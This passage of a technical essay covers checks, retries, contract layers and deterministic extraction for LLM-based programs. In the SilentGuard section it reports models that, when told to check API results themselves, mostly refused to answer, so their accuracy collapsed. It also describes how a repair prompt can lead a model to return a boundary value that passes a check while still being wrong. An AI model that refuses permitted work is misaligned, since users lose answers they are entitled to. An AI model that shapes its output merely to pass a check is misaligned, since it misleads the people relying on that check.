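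Doing nothing is not always safe either. In Leveson's chemical reactor example, the computer responded to a fault by leaving everything as it was, including an open valve. When a process is already under way, the safe response may be another action, and a monitor has to start that action early enough for it to work.

### What retries buy

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a check passes every right output and 25% of wrong ones. Each call then has three possible results:

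- The output is right and passes: 0.80
- The output is wrong and passes: 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05
- The output is wrong and the check rejects it: 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15

The program accepts 85% of outputs, and 0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 94% of those are right. If it keeps calling the model until an output passes, it makes 1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18 calls on average.

The improvement from 80% to 94% comes entirely from the check. If each attempt is independent, retries change how often the program gets an answer, but not how reliable that answer is:

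| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right output | Accepts a wrong output | Accepts nothing | Accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 5.8% | 2.3% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 94.1% |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that the share of accepted outputs that are wrong does not depend on the number of attempts. That share is w / (1 − ρ), where w is the chance that an attempt is wrong but passes the check, and ρ is the chance that the check rejects an attempt.

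Retries slightly increase the number of wrong outputs that get through. This matters if a clerk would otherwise have handled the rejected invoices correctly, because each successful retry then replaces a right answer with one that has a 6% chance of being wrong.

The quality of the check matters much more. Let p be the model's accuracy, a the share of right outputs that pass, and b the share of wrong outputs that pass. The share of accepted outputs that are right is

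p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If a and b are equal, this is just p. A check that tests only the schema usually has this problem, because right and wrong outputs both match it. With constrained decoding, nearly every output passes, so accepted outputs are still right only 80% of the time.

Even 94% accuracy per step is low for a long chain, since 20 independent steps would all be right in only about 30% of completed runs. To raise that 30% to 95% with the same model, the check would have to catch about 99% of wrong outputs.

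### When errors repeat

In the calculation above, every attempt has an independent 80% chance of being right. Suppose instead that the model always gets the same 80 of 100 invoices right and the other 20 wrong. The effect of retries then depends on whether its wrong answers vary between attempts.

If the model returns the same wrong amount every time, the check gives the same verdict every time. Five of the wrong amounts pass immediately, and the other 15 never pass, so retries only waste time and money. If the model returns a different wrong amount on each attempt, and each has a 25% chance of passing, the program keeps trying until one gets through. The table gives the share of accepted outputs that are right:

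| Attempts allowed | Fresh 80% chance each time | Same wrong answer each time | Different wrong answers, same 20 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 94% | 94% | 87% |
| 10 | 94% | 94% | 81% |

With unlimited attempts, the last figure falls to 80%, so the check achieves nothing.

Real errors often repeat. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models many versions of the same school maths problems, with different names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the question contained the fraction 2/7. A majority vote over many attempts removed random errors but left systematic ones like this.

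Retries can achieve much less than they would if each attempt were independent. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites a coding agent that solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt. Independent attempts would have solved 86.7% within five tries, but the agent solved only 49.5%. Yang attributes the shortfall to some tasks being harder than others.

Another coding agent, Verdent, solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, compared with the 98.6% expected if the attempts were independent. Yang offers a different explanation here, that the failed attempt stays in the context and makes the next one worse. Yang's model fits the data almost perfectly if later attempts succeed only about 11% of the time, but a good fit was guaranteed because the model has one adjustable number and only one result to match. The result could also occur because the tasks left after the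 first attempt are harder. A developer can still easily test whether starting each retry with a clean context helps.

The checks also become less reliable as attempts add up. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models rewrite small programs until the programs passed a basic set of tests, then judged the results with a more thorough set. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, and were more likely to end with a wrong program passing the basic tests. When the researchers assigned a penalty to accepting a wrong program, the best limit was often below ten attempts, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. For a weak model and a high penalty, the best limit could be zero.

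*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts rechecked answers that had passed. An output that passes on the eighth attempt therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first. A developer could set a low limit on retries and record how many attempts each accepted output took.

### Contract layers that ask for repairs

Many programs tell the model what went wrong instead of just repeating the request. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a software layer that does this around every model call ("DbC" stands for design by contract). The layer checks the types and preconditions of the input, calls the model, then checks the types and postconditions of the output. When a check fails, it adds the error message to a new prompt and asks for a repair, up to a set limit. The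 prompt also includes errors from earlier attempts, so the model is less likely to repeat them.

The layer can repair inputs as well as outputs. Meyer would leave a broken precondition for the caller to fix, but here a model may fill in a missing field, perhaps with a default value, and the program continues. This is convenient, but it can hide that the caller never had the information.

The program continues even if the repairs fail, using either the raw output or a default value of the right type. Leoveanu-Condrei wants contract failures never to stop the system. That would suit the word game, but an invoice program could pay an amount that had just failed its check, unless the calling code also looked at whether the contract held.

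Leoveanu-Condrei also proposes that any two agents that satisfy the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts, though they may differ in how often they succeed, what they cost and what harder contracts they could satisfy. The claim is close to true by definition, and the same principle lets a developer replace findMax with a faster version. Its usefulness depends on the contract. If the help-desk contract requires only that the output be one of three labels, a model that is right 98% of the time is equivalent to one that labels every email "billing".

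Repair attempts also don't fit the retry calculation, because the error message changes what the model is likely to return. Suppose the invoice reader returns £1,500 and the program sends back an error message stating that the amount must not exceed the order value of £1,200. The easiest repair is to return £1,200, which passes even if the company owes £900. The check may pass a larger share of wrong outputs than it did on first attempts. Leoveanu-Condrei doesn't report how often repairs succeed or lead to a false acceptance.

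### A contract before or after the first attempt

In *Executable but Wrong*, Ding (2026) measured when a contract helps, using short programs that play music. A request might ask for 120 beats per minute, a kick drum on every quarter of a cycle, and four bass notes within a certain range. Code can check each requirement by running the program and examining its notes. Of 4,000 programs written by four models, 81% compiled but only 16% met every requirement.

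One experiment gave models 600 faulty programs to repair, with up to three attempts each. Half the time they received a general message that the program had failed. Otherwise, the message identified the broken rule, the note that broke it, the expected value and the code responsible. For example, it might say that the first kick came an eighth of a cycle late and identify the command that delayed it. Another experiment gave models the full contract before their first attempt at writing a program:

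| When the model received help | Without the contract's details | With them |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure, GLM-5.2 | 5.2% repaired | 16.0% repaired |
| After a failure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% repaired | 19.2% repaired |
| Before the first attempt, four models | 23.2% correct | 18.7% correct |

The original request already included the program's requirements, so the contract gave the model no new information before the first attempt. Ding suggests that it gave the model a second, longer description to translate into code, but presents this as an explanation after the fact. The effect also varied by model, with GPT-5.6 Terra doing almost 12 percentage points worse with the contract and GLM-5.2 doing about the same. The message after a failure did contain new information, because code had run the program and found the mistake.

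These results don't contradict Onagh and Nayebi's finding that a long template helped people get better code, since their template could lead people to add missing requirements. But the results do suggest that pasting a formal contract into a prompt won't necessarily help. Keeping the contract in code and sending the model specific failures may work better.

It is less clear which details in the message matter. In a separate test on 600 artificial faults, adding the offending note or its location in the code changed the repair rate by less than one percentage point. Even with detailed feedback, more than 80% of the programs in the main repair experiment stayed broken, so a program using this method still needs a way to stop retrying.

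Ding's system sensibly uses code, not the model, to decide whether a repair succeeded. The code reruns each program and checks the entire contract, so a repair that removed a wrong bass note by deleting the whole bass track would fail.

### Repairing outputs without asking the model again

Sometimes the output is right and only needs translating into terms the program can use. In *Run-Time Prevention of Software Integration Failures of Machine Learning APIs*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran 55 applications on 100 inputs each. About 16% of the tests failed, and all but four of the 860 failures were silent. Roughly two-thirds involved correct outputs that the application could not handle. For example, one application estimates the depth of a flood from the vehicles in a photo. Its list of labels includes "Car" and "Van" but not "Vehicle", so it ignores a car that the service labels "Vehicle".

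The researchers built SmartGear, which sits between the service and the application. It identifies which labels the application reacts to. If none of these appear in the output, it uses Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find a related label. For example, an application that sorts photos of household repairs looks for "Light", but the service returns "Roof lantern". Wikidata lists a roof lantern as a kind of light, so SmartGear adds "Light" to the output and the application puts the photo in the right category.

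SmartGear also handles some wrong outputs by comparing results that should agree. If a service finds a van in one video frame but not in an almost identical one, at least one result is probably wrong. SmartGear combines several results to decide whether the van is there. On 65 applications, it detected 70% of incompatible outputs and prevented 67% of the potential failures, raising the share of correct runs from 84% to 95%.

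This would be harder with a language model's free text, because there may be no list of labels to match. A developer who writes the schema can also avoid many mismatches by listing the labels the program expects.

### Giving the model less to decide

A program needs fewer checks if the model does less. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a program that turns the log of an industrial work shift into a summary for the next crew. The first version gave a model the whole log and asked for the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section.

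The engineers then listed every field in the summary and asked whether its value already existed in the log. More than half did, including times, record numbers, severity levels and operators' descriptions. The redesigned program has four stages:

1. Code copies these values from the log.
2. The model decides only what needs judgement, such as which section a record belongs in and what kind of event it describes. Each answer refers to a record by its number.
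3. Code combines the two. It always takes the copied fields from the log, even if the model has returned a different value.
4. The model links each conclusion in the finished summary to the records that support it.

A model can no longer change a severity level from "high" to "low" in the summary, because it no longer writes that field. The invoice program could likewise copy the supplier's name and the order value from the company's records and use the model only to find the amount due.

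On 15 synthetic logs, the share of summaries with all required content rose from 0% to 47% with the new design. The remaining failures all came from logs where the operator had recorded no conditions, so the engineers added entries stating what the program had examined and that it had found nothing. This raised the share to 73% and then 100%.

These figures measure whether the sections were complete. Microsoft does not report how accurate the model's decisions were. Some of the improvement came from code filling empty sections. If the model misses a follow-up task, the program may now record that none were found, and the next crew could reasonably read this as confirmation that there were none. The copied fields improve reliability, but the decisions left to the model still need testing.

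Oliveira's word game changed in a similar way. At first, the model chose the word, category and difficulty and wrote five hints. It often broke the rules, for example by choosing words of the wrong length. After five days of development, the game took its words from a prepared list and the model wrote only three short hints. This was one developer using very small models, and a stronger model would probably need less help. The approach also works only if somebody can prepare the list or find the values elsewhere.

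### The cost of checking

Retries cause delays. Requests take 1.18 calls on average, but 15% need at least two and so take about twice as long or more. If the check is itself a model call, the average rises to about 2.35 calls. Fixed rules can reduce the number of model calls. Ding's system used 79% fewer when it tried simple repairs in code first, and it repaired 91% of programs instead of 85%. Most of those programs had artificial faults that suited the rules, so the reduction would probably be smaller for real faults.

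Checks can also reject correct outputs. If the check in the retry calculation rejected 10% of correct outputs, the program would need 1.30 calls on average, and the share of accepted outputs that were correct would fall slightly, to 93.5%. The problem would be worse if the check always rejected the same correct outputs. For example, if a restaurant left a new dish off the list in its program, the program would reject every order for that dish, however often the model tried again.

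Models that write checks can make this mistake on a larger scale. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checks that models had written for AI agents' work. Checks that rejected every test case, good or bad, caused 88–96% of the false rejections. In one batch of 222 checks, about a third rejected everything. Running each new check on a few known-good outputs would reveal the problem before it blocked real work.

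Asking the model to do the checking can have a similar effect. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on APIs that sometimes returned wrong results without an error. Without a guard, the models gave wrong answers in 59–89% of runs with a fault. When told to check the results themselves, they gave wrong answers in 4.5% of those runs, but their accuracy in runs without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer. With SilentGuard, the paper's own system, at most 1.4% of answers were wrong, and accuracy in runs without a fault was 98.1%. A developer who measured only wrong answers would miss this large difference in accuracy.

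Code can't check everything, such as whether the model has put avocado on two bowls when the customer wanted it on one. The program can instead ask the customer, "Two vegan bowls, both with avocado?" But people may stop reading such questions if they appear with every order. Asking whenever a reply contains extras on more than one of the same item would catch this error, whereas asking only when the model has split an order into different items would miss it, because the model's mistake was failing to split the order.
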